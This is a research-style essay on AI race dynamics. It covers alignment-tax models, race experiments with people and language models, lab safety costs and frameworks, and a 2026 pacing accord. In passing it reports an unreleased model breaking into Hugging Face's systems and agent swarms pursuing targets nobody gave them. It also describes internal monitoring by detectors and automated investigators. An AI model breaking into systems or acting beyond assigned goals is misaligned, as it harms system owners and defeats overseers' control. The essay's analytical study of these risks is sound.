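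The model uses a curve that gives the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough in safety shifts the curve, so the company can build a safer system with the same performance as before. But it can instead build a more capable system that is no safer than its old one. Competition pushes companies towards the second option, and can leave systems no safer than they were before the breakthrough.

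This stops when companies reach what the model calls the performance boundary, where more performance becomes prohibitively expensive. A company there is already going as fast as it can, so any safety improvement lowers the risk. Modeling Cooperation therefore concludes that safety improvements may help most when companies don't care much about safety. Careful companies have been holding back, and a small improvement gives them a reason to speed up, so total safety may not rise at all until alignment becomes cheap enough to bring them to the boundary.

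Gan's results are consistent with this. Four racing laboratories already put the maximum of 95% into capability research, so they can't speed up any further. If safety research becomes twice as productive, their risk falls from 81% to 44%, and they don't offset any of that gain by racing faster. This limit can move, however. Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety improvement might encourage researchers to develop new technology that makes higher performance feasible, in which case laboratories would again offset part of the safety gain.

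### When cheaper safety raises the total risk

Compensation usually offsets only part of a safety gain, but it can in principle exceed the gain, so that a safety improvement makes disaster more likely. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, contains a worked example. Two states are learning about a dangerous technology, and one is a step ahead. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait until it has learned more. The weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster, and losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster.

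If the most powerful version carries a risk above roughly 20%, both states can be content to wait, and if they draw level, they use the weaker version. When that risk is between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits but the leader doesn't. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

The draft's formulas put the total chance of disaster at about 4% when the most powerful version carries a 22% risk, a level at which the states hardly ever cause a disaster. If researchers then cut the risk to 16%, they remove the fear that had kept everybody waiting, both states rush to deploy, and the total rises to about 17%. Even cutting the risk to 5%, the same as in the weaker version, would leave the total slightly above 5%.

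For this to happen, developers must already be holding back out of fear, and the improvement must be just large enough to end their restraint but too small to make the technology safe. The example also exaggerates the effect because its states can choose among only a few versions, so they jump between them, while real developers might move gradually. In the safety-performance tradeoff model, total risk rises only if the improvement also works at every level of performance and the outcome of the race depends on performance through one particular formula. Modeling Cooperation considers both conditions restrictive and thinks the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

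Lowering the alignment tax is also less likely to backfire in a winner-take-all race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the more rivals mind losing, the more danger they accept before they hold back. When the winner takes everything, they are already using the risky version, so making it safer simply lowers the risk. Backfiring is mostly a concern in races with moderate stakes, where developers still have some caution to lose. In a winner-take-all race they have little left, and lowering the alignment tax is one of the few things that reliably helps.

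### Cheaper compute

Computing power pays for both safety and speed, and its price can push developers either way. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s, according to

p = B × (compute for performance)^β

s = A × (compute for safety)^α × p^(−θ).

Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of spending are, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with more spending. The paper measures the safety tax with θ. If performance rises by 1% and the developer doesn't spend more on safety, s falls by about θ%.

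If cheaper compute leads a developer to double both kinds of spending, the odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, a 90% chance of avoiding disaster falls to 86% if θ is 2 and rises to 91% if θ is 0.5. In a race between identical developers, more expensive compute therefore raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β, which means that better performance makes safety harder faster than extra spending can offset. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpfulness and harmlessness improve with model size at similar rates, which would suggest a low θ. But that finding comes from early chatbots and may not apply to systems whose work people can't easily check.

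A government or cloud company could also give one developer a discount. If the discount is enormous, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100% because, as with a long lead, nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. This fails if the developer values performance for its own sake, because it will then spend the discount on performance. Small discounts are less reliable, and when the safety tax is high they can make a disaster more likely.

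Who should get a modest discount also depends on θ. When safety and performance conflict sharply, giving it to the leader is usually better than giving it to the laggard, because a longer lead relieves the pressure on the developer most likely to win. In some of these cases, giving no one a discount is better still. When safety and performance conflict only a little and any developer can cause a disaster, the laggard is the better choice, because falling far behind would tempt it to cut corners.

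Making safety cheaper for the most careful developer can increase the risk of disaster, because its rival may take less care to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that. If the rival gets the discount instead, it feels less pressure and can invest more in safety, while the careful developer doesn't become reckless because it has fallen behind. Helping the careful developer is clearly better only when its rival thinks safety is almost trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer and checked these claims for many combinations of parameter values but didn't prove them, so there may be exceptions.

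In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, Jensen writes that changing compute prices alone doesn't look especially promising. Jensen expects more from discounts for developers that pass a safety audit, although the model doesn't include them. Such a discount would lower the net cost of being safe, while a general price cut also makes speed cheaper.

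## What people and language models do in race experiments

All of these models assume that developers work out their best choice and take it. Experiments can test whether people do this. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) devised the game on which the two main experiments on AI races are based. In each round, a player develops either safely, at speed 1, or unsafely, at a higher speed s. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, and players who finish together share it. Unsafe play can cause a setback that wipes out the player's own earnings. The probability of a setback is p for a player who is unsafe in every round and p/2 for one who is unsafe in half of them.

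Suppose the prize is much larger than anything the players earn along the way. Two unsafe players finish s times as fast as two safe ones, so per round their race is worth (1 − p)s times as much. Both players therefore do better if both are safe when

p > 1 − 1/s.

The right side is the share of full speed that a safe player gives up, which is the alignment tax, t, in Fudenberg and Koh's model. So the players should want everyone to be safe whenever the risk is larger than the tax.

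Han and colleagues don't expect them to get there. In their model, players copy whoever earns more, and safe play is likelier to take over than unsafe play only if p > 1 − 1/(3s). Rearranged, this says that the tax must be below

t = 3p − 2.

At a 90% risk, a tax of up to 70% of full speed survives. At a risk of 67% or less, no tax survives, because an unsafe player who is even slightly faster takes the whole prize from a safe one. If being safe slows players by a third, as it does in the experiments, they face a dilemma at any risk between 33% and 78%, because they would all gain from being safe but drift towards being unsafe.

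These conditions hold only if the prize is close. When the prize is so far off that earnings along the way matter more, safe play can win even at much lower risks. At a 60% risk, unsafe players take over in Han and colleagues' short races, but safe players take over in their very long ones.

### The best choice for a leader and a laggard

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned this into a game for two people. A safe player moves 1 step a round and an unsafe player moves 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, because each round from the fifth on has a 20% chance of being the last. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a player who wins or ties can have a setback, and the loser keeps what they earned in the rounds.

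The tax on a safe round is half a step, which is a third of full speed, plus 1.4 points, or about 3 pence. A safe player earns 1 point instead of 2.4 against a safe rival, and 0.6 instead of 2 against an unsafe one. The game is close to winner-take-all because the player with more steps wins for certain and a loser typically leaves with fewer than 20 points.

A leader who is one step ahead can play one safe round and still win outright, even if the rival is unsafe in every remaining round. Each further half step of lead allows one more safe round. In a nine-round race, a safe round lowers the leader's risk by a ninth of the maximum. With about 115 points at stake, that reduction is worth 7.7 points if the maximum risk is 60% and 11.5 if it is 90%, far more than the 1.4 points the leader gives up by playing safe. If the maximum is 10%, the reduction is worth only 1.3 points, so the leader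 roughly breaks even. At the two higher risks, the leader should therefore use its lead to play safe rounds, as in the 2013 model.

A player that is behind risks a setback only if it catches up. An unsafe round gives it 1.4 extra points and a chance to catch up, so it should nearly always play unsafe, whatever the maximum risk.

For players who start level, the paper's formulas give these average earnings if each makes the same choice in every round:

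| Player's choice, and rival's | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, rival safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, rival unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe, rival safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe, rival unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, this is a trust dilemma, because each player does best to match the other. Mutual safety earns more than mutual recklessness from a maximum risk of 13%, compared with 33% in the original game, because unsafe players here don't collect the prize any sooner. But players can change their choice during the race. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win, and even at a 90% maximum it raises a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99. Only the threat of retaliation deters players from doing this. Fernández Domingos and Han compare four simple strategies and find that at 90% the only stable one is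 to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. At 10% and 60%, only unsafe play is stable.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Each person got £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn up to £5 more. They had to pass a comprehension test, then played the role of companies competing for "technological supremacy". After every round they saw both players' progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

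The table shows how often they chose to be unsafe from the second round on. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) calculated the predictions in the fourth column from an evolutionary model of the game. The last column converts people's choices into the average speed they gave up.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Predicted | Tax paid, as a share of full speed |
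|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99% | 12% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98% | 15% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 2% | 15% |

People played safely more often than the theory predicts when the risk was low or moderate, and far less often when it was high. When the maximum risk was 90%, a winner who was unsafe in 56% of rounds had about an even chance of losing everything. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted more safe play at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. People who accepted bigger gambles in a separate task weren't more reckless in the race.

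The drop from 64% to 56% is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but risk may not have caused it. The researchers ran the three versions one after another between June 2024 and July 2025, adding the 10% version last, and the mix of players differed between them. South Africans made up 23% of the players in the 60% version, 43% in the 90% version and 69% in the 10% version. After adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the maximum risk makes no significant difference.

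An adjusted version of the theory fits the averages better, but only by assuming that players respond very weakly to their earnings. A player who tossed a coin every round would be unsafe 50% of the time, which is closer to people's actual rate than any of the three predictions.

### Whether a lead made people safer

A rival's last move had a clearer effect than the risk did. After a safe move, a player's odds of making an unsafe one were about 1.8 times as high if its rival had just made an unsafe move. But in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

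The evidence on leads is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. The main analysis lets the effect of a lead depend on what both players did in the previous round. Adding up its coefficients gives the change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each extra step of lead:

| Previous round | Change in odds per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −7% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
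| Both unsafe | +23% |

The first row fits the theory. A player with a 50% chance of being unsafe when level would have a 43% chance when one step ahead and a 57% chance when one step behind. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. After an unsafe round of their own, players who were ahead instead seem to have been more reckless. In the simpler analysis that averages over all four situations, a lead makes no significant difference.

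This doesn't refute the race models, because the experiment didn't assign leads at random. Players got ahead by being unsafe, so the leaders include many people who were reckless from the start, which could hide any tendency for players to act more safely once they lead. Pham and colleagues find that winners in this data were unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. A better test would give a head start to a randomly chosen player.

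The analysis also assumes that the effect of a lead is linear from far behind to far ahead. The 2013 model's most distinctive prediction is that people feel the most pressure when they are exactly level, and a linear analysis can't test that. Where laggards were more reckless, they may not have feared falling behind. Under the rules, a player who expects to lose has no setback to worry about and can take the extra 1.4 points.

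### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game, apparently each against a copy of itself. For five of them, the paper reports how often they were unsafe at each level of risk:

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
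| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, though they were still unsafe in most rounds at 90% risk. The two OpenAI models hardly responded to the risk. GPT-5.4 nano came closest to people on average, but its behaviour depended on different things. The rival's last move was the best predictor of a person's next choice but one of the worst predictors of GPT-5.4 nano's.

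Of the other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe in 22% of the first five rounds and Claude Opus 5 in 33%. Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. Its 33% average over the three versions implies that it was nearly always safe at 60% too. At 60%, it therefore gave up a third of its speed, the full tax, although no tax survives at that risk in the equilibrium analysis.

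That pattern gives both players the highest joint earnings in the game. Players who can count on their rival to choose as they do would also be expected to follow it, since they need only compare 59 points for mutual safety with 61, 27 or 7 for mutual recklessness. Two copies of a consistent model will make matching choices whether or not they reason this way. Competing laboratories can't count on that, so the result is little evidence of what Opus 5 would do against a less careful rival.

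People also varied much more than any model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds of all the races into eleven typical patterns and found all eleven among the human players. GPT-5 nano followed one of three mostly safe patterns 95% of the time, and Opus 5 followed only two patterns. A simulated race between copies of one model would therefore leave out the possibility that one unusually reckless competitor sets the pace for everyone.

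The models' results call for more caution, partly because the prompt can outweigh almost every other factor. When the prompt described the company's executive at the risk-seeking end of a six-level scale rather than the cautious end, unsafe play rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The rates in the table come from prompts without such a description, but they could still depend on the wording.

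It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that isn't one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about updating the state of the race and 17% of those about expected earnings. It played safe every time when the game was described as a technology race, but was unsafe in up to about a third of rounds when the same rules were presented with other stories. Stronger models can probably keep track of a nine-round race better, but five of the seven are small or fast versions, so the experiment doesn't show how the most capable models of 2026 would play.

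### More than two players

In Han and colleagues' model, adding players makes unsafe play win over a wider range of risks, because a larger group is more likely to include a reckless player who takes the prize. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) finds that the pressure to play unsafely depends on who competes with whom. There is less unsafe play when a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few than when everyone has the same number of competitors.

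Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five copies of the two OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano was unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of rounds, and GPT-5.4 nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. GPT-5.4 nano was much more reckless in these races than with one rival, but the two sets of races weren't matched, and adding players also changes the payoffs. Under the game's formula, when everyone plays safe, each player gains 1 point a round in a group of two but loses 0.2 in a group of five. The extra recklessness could be a response to the lower payoff for playing safe rather than to the number of rivals.

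These races also give some support to the prediction that players in the lead act more safely. GPT-5 nano was unsafe in 20% of rounds when it was in first place or tied for it, 30% when it was in the middle, and 33% when it was last. GPT-5.4 nano's rates barely differed, at 84%, 85% and 87%. When the prompt described a risk-seeking executive, the order reversed for GPT-5 nano, to 63%, 54% and 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect the same selection problem as in the human data, since copies that had already played unsafely were more likely to be in front.

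### What the experiments hold fixed

Neither experiment varied the tax. Players always gave up half a step for a safe round and, in two-player races, 1.4 points, so the results can't show how large the tax must be before people stop playing safe. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the race with different safe speeds, such as 1.4, 1.2 and 1, and see at which speed safe play collapses.

The stakes were also small. A player who lost everything lost only a few pounds, and bored players might have picked at random. Larger prizes might make people respond more to the risk, or make them want to win more. Everyone could also see who was ahead, so the experiments don't test the predictions about secrecy. A version that showed players only their own progress would be easy to run.

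The game's lack of a shared catastrophe matters more. A setback hurts only the winner who caused it, so a laggard has no reason to hold back for the sake of safety, and a leader has no reason to fear a reckless rival except as a competitor. In all the models where fear of catastrophe supports restraint, the catastrophe hurts everyone.

Experiments have studied shared disasters, but without a race. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), each member of a group gets 10 tokens a round and decides how many to put towards preventing a flood. If the group gives an average of 6 or more, everyone keeps their remaining tokens. If it gives less, there is an 80% chance that everyone loses them. When everyone gives 6, each player keeps 4 tokens for certain, while a player who gives nothing keeps 2 on average if the group falls short, so people who trust each other should contribute.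 Adding a prize for whoever has the most tokens left would create a race, and changing the required average would vary the tax.

Wargames come closer to the real stakes, though the stakes are only imagined. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advise the American president. They first hear that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

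Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Both findings agree with the race models, in which the tolerable alignment tax is smaller when losing is worse and can be larger when a catastrophe would be worse. But the participants already held these beliefs, so another attitude may explain the pattern. For example, someone who distrusts China may both expect a decisive advantage and favour an aggressive response.

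Girven counts 52 RAND exercise sessions on nine scenarios involving AGI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games of another exercise, Intelligence Rising, over four years. The organisers of such exercises could test the effect of beliefs directly by telling half the groups, chosen at random, that a six-month lead would be decisive and the other half that it would soon fade.

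## What AI laboratories pay for safety, and when their rules let them stop

In the experiments, a safe round always meant losing the same half step, but AI laboratories choose among safety measures with very different costs. Some of those costs are now public. OpenAI has given the most detail, because two events made it slow its training in the summer of 2026. One of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules.

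OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It put its largest planned run on hold without giving an end date. It also halted research jobs in which a model could run code or reach the internet, and restarted them as they met stricter security requirements. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

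### Compute, refusals and lost ability

OpenAI expanded its monitoring at the same time. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. If that overhead applied to all of a laboratory's compute, the conversion formula gives a one-off delay of 29 days at tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, or 17 days at fiftyfold growth. The real delay should be shorter, since monitoring covers only part of what a laboratory runs.

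In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike judged that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. OpenAI accepts a 20% tax on its internal work, where no customer can switch to a cheaper supplier.

The alignment tax on products has fallen quickly. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) tested filters that read both the user's request and the model's answer and block help with weapons. The filters added 23.7% to the compute needed for an answer and made Anthropic's Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported filters that refuse 0.05% of ordinary traffic and use a fortieth of the compute of Anthropic's baseline classifier. Anthropic made these reductions without weakening its commitment to filters at least as robust as the first ones.

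An overhead on answers raises the price of a product. It delays the next model only if the filters take chips or money away from research, so converting the 23.7% overhead into time, which gives 34 days at tenfold annual growth, sets an upper limit on the delay.

Lost ability is harder to convert into lost time, because nobody knows how many weeks of progress a few points on a reasoning test are worth, and a laboratory can often recover them with a better training recipe. InstructGPT's alignment tax was negative for most uses, but the model still got worse at some question-answering and translation tests. OpenAI recovered most of that loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) found that training models that reason at length before answering to refuse harmful requests restored their safety but made them worse at reasoning.

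Testing before release takes time, and the time allowed for it fell for a while. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had found that some testers were getting days instead of the months they once had. A US executive order of June 2026 restored a little of that time by providing for a 30-day review of powerful models before release. According to PPC Land, an earlier draft had set 90 days, and President Trump put off signing it after the industry objected.

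The share of compute that goes to safety research is the least documented of these costs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes 5%. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superintelligence alignment team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, but Fortune reported the next year that the team never received it. If compute grows tenfold a year, a laboratory that gives 5% of it to safety falls about eight days behind a rival that gives nothing. At 25%, the share that AI Futures Project proposes, it falls 46 days behind. Both figures assume that safety research does not improve capability, though it often does.

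### How long the leads are

The visible lead among the top laboratories lasts weeks. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index. Three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. A single change in the ranking is weak evidence, and it partly reflects when each company chose to release. But it suggests that a leading developer should count on a lead of about three weeks. In that time, effective compute grows by 14% at the tenfold rate and 25% at the fiftyfold rate.

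The lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is longer. Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For hacking ability alone, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

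The table sets the costs beside these leads. The last column uses tenfold growth.

| Measure | Delay at 10× a year | Delay at 50× a year | Shortest lead that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research at 5% of compute | 8 days | 5 days | Three weeks |
| OpenAI's training pause | 14 days | 14 days | Three weeks |
| Monitoring at 20%, on all compute | 29 days | 17 days | Three months |
| Government review, as signed | 30 days | 30 days | Three months |
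| Anthropic's release delay of November 2026 | 42 days | 42 days | Three months |
| Safety research at 25% of compute | 46 days | 27 days | Three months |
| Government review, as first drafted | 90 days | 90 days | Three months, with nothing to spare |

Each of these measures sets a laboratory back by less than its three-month lead over open-weight models, but only the smallest setbacks are shorter than the lead one top laboratory has over another. Together, the setbacks can exceed even the three-month lead. A laboratory that paused training for two weeks, monitored everything, delayed its release by six weeks and then waited 30 days for government review would lose 115 days. If the government did its review during the six-week delay, the total would be 85 days, just under three months.

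A safety requirement matters less in a race when it applies to everyone. A review applied to all American laboratories leaves their order unchanged, and only developers outside the rule gain on them. The 90-day review in the draft would have used up the entire lead that Raschka measured over Kimi. The industry may have objected for another reason, since three extra months without sales would be unwelcome in any case.

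OpenAI's two-week pause is close to the 12 days that two evenly matched developers could tolerate in the earlier calculation, which assumes that luck matters and that each sees a 15% risk of disaster. The similarity means little, because the 12 days depend on a guess about luck and OpenAI was also holding back its largest run. It is more telling that a version of Astra was one of the two top models on the Artificial Analysis index three months after the pause. If the slightest edge decided this race, stopping for two weeks should have put OpenAI out of contention.

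Anthropic went through something similar in June. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) still described Anthropic as "currently winning that AI race". Losing twenty days of sales does not mean losing twenty days of research, though, and Anthropic's closest rival also faced restrictions. Both episodes show that a leading laboratory can absorb an interruption of a few weeks, but not what would happen if every new model brought one.

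### What OpenAI may do when a rival is careless

In a race, a developer's rules matter mostly for what they let it do when a rival ignores similar rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. OpenAI doesn't release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a "Critical" capability, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, so a suspicion about Astra affected training as well as the release date.

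The same revision added a provision that OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay more protective than the other developer's.

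The test of added risk resembles Tan's argument that restraint adds no safety if a rival will deploy anyway. But OpenAI's condition applies only after a rival has released something, whereas Tan's developers give up restraint as soon as they expect a rival to deploy.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rivals also changes how far standards can fall. In the 2013 model, two equal teams undercut each other step by step until neither takes any precautions. If both teams followed OpenAI's clause, the undercutting would stop after one step, because a team may lower its standards towards its rival's level but never below it. A single competitor without such a clause could still lead the others to lower their standards almost to its own level. OpenAI also judges for itself whose safeguards are more protective, and no outsider has to confirm that judgment.

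In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its safety requirements without waiting for rivals to do the same. It also began to rewrite its whole safety framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### How Anthropic's promise became conditional

Anthropic made the strongest promise of any leading laboratory and has weakened it in stages. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in version 2, published in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided it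 admitted the risk and pressed the American government to regulate.

Some rule changes in 2024 and 2025 lowered the tax without any reference to rivals. Anthropic doubled the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well. On 14 May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its third level of security has to stop, and eight days later it put that level into effect for the first time. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers in question came mainly from large numbers of users, not from a few thieves on the staff. That may be right, but a company that disagreed would have had to choose between better security and a later launch.

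Version 3, of 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others go on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. In the models' terms, a developer that holds back changes who causes the danger more than it changes the total amount of danger.

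Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. So the company dropped its promise because of what it expected its rivals to do, before finding out whether it could keep it. The race models predict this, since a developer in equilibrium responds to the choice it expects its rivals to make.

An appendix now makes the remaining commitments depend on the state of the race. The last row of the table follows from what the appendix omits.

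| Situation | Commitment | Tax it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until its lead is no longer significant | Up to the lead |
| All close competitors can show strong safety | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary | Whatever the rivals pay |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more | Make a significant effort to match it, not necessarily with a delay | Little or none |
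| Close competitors are careless | None | None promised |

The first row nearly matches the rule Armstrong and colleagues derived for a race in which losing is as bad as disaster. The leader uses its lead for safety work and stops when the lead runs out. The second row is conditional cooperation, which can hold in Fudenberg and Koh's model if each firm sees what the other is doing.

The conditions in both rows are hard to meet. They cover only models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at up to five times the cost, or that coincide with a doubling of the pace of progress that AI plausibly caused. (If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the pace means growth of about 81-fold.) Anthropic also needs "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every one of them is safe. It will rarely have either, because public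 leads are about three weeks and the best systems are hidden.

Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, and a revision in April 2026 made this explicit. On 2 December 2026 it still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy (Anthropic, 2026), so the policy did not require the release delay it had announced two days earlier.

Google DeepMind had put a similar condition into its Frontier Safety Framework by February 2025. It recommended some safeguards to the whole industry, because they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on theirs. Semafor reported that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has since joined Amodei in suggesting that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. All three laboratories therefore reserve the right to do less for safety if others don't do their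 part. OpenAI can invoke that right only after a rival's careless release, while Anthropic has no obligation until it has positive evidence about its rivals.

### The call to slow down together

If each company's restraint depends on the others', someone has to propose a common pace. In June 2026, OpenAI argued in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left "to any one lab, company, or special interest group". Amodei nevertheless proposed a common pace on 12 September.

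In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to accelerate its own development that summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown that a swarm of agents could pursue a target nobody gave it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, could take over the entire internet. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies continue training but take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders confirm they do.

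The plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some of these agreements are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step.

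That choice fits the race models well. A laboratory that works with evaluators gives up some secrecy but little speed, so one company can do this alone. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but a year is about four times the lead over the best open-weight model and seventeen times the three-week gap between top laboratories. No laboratory's lead is long enough to cover such a delay, which is presumably why Amodei presents coordination as a way to gain the time without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead.

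If American laboratories alone took an extra year, a Chinese developer three months behind would pass them unless it slowed down too. Amodei proposes holding back the rival with chip export controls while seeking an agreement. It is uncertain whether this would stretch the American lead from months to a year, and he concedes that verifying compliance abroad would be hard.

By that night the heads of rivals OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh, who also counts Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had argued against slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* records that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to support the tools needed for pacing, and that critics expected government intervention mainly to protect the leading companies.

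Karpf makes a version of that criticism. Anthropic was ahead, profitable and about to sell shares to the public, and a general slowdown tends to preserve the companies' rankings. This explains why a leader would ask for one. It explains less well why Sam Altman and Elon Musk would agree, since their companies would stay behind, unless they expected no slowdown to happen. Endorsing a rule that binds everybody requires no sacrifice until the rule exists. The endorsement is consistent with a sincere wish for mutual restraint and with an unwillingness to give up anything alone.

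### What the companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Mascellino describes its four layers. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including any attempt to get into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks again. An independent board committee receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that the measures might one day become law.

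The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it leaves the pace of the race unchanged. President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, as Basu reported. The accord could spread a cost that some companies already bore. If every signatory pays for monitoring and audits, the cost no longer works as a tax in the race between them. That depends on the audits being comparable, because a company that hires a lenient auditor keeps part of the advantage of skipping them.

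In a roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic then promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors), and pacing of the frontier in general.

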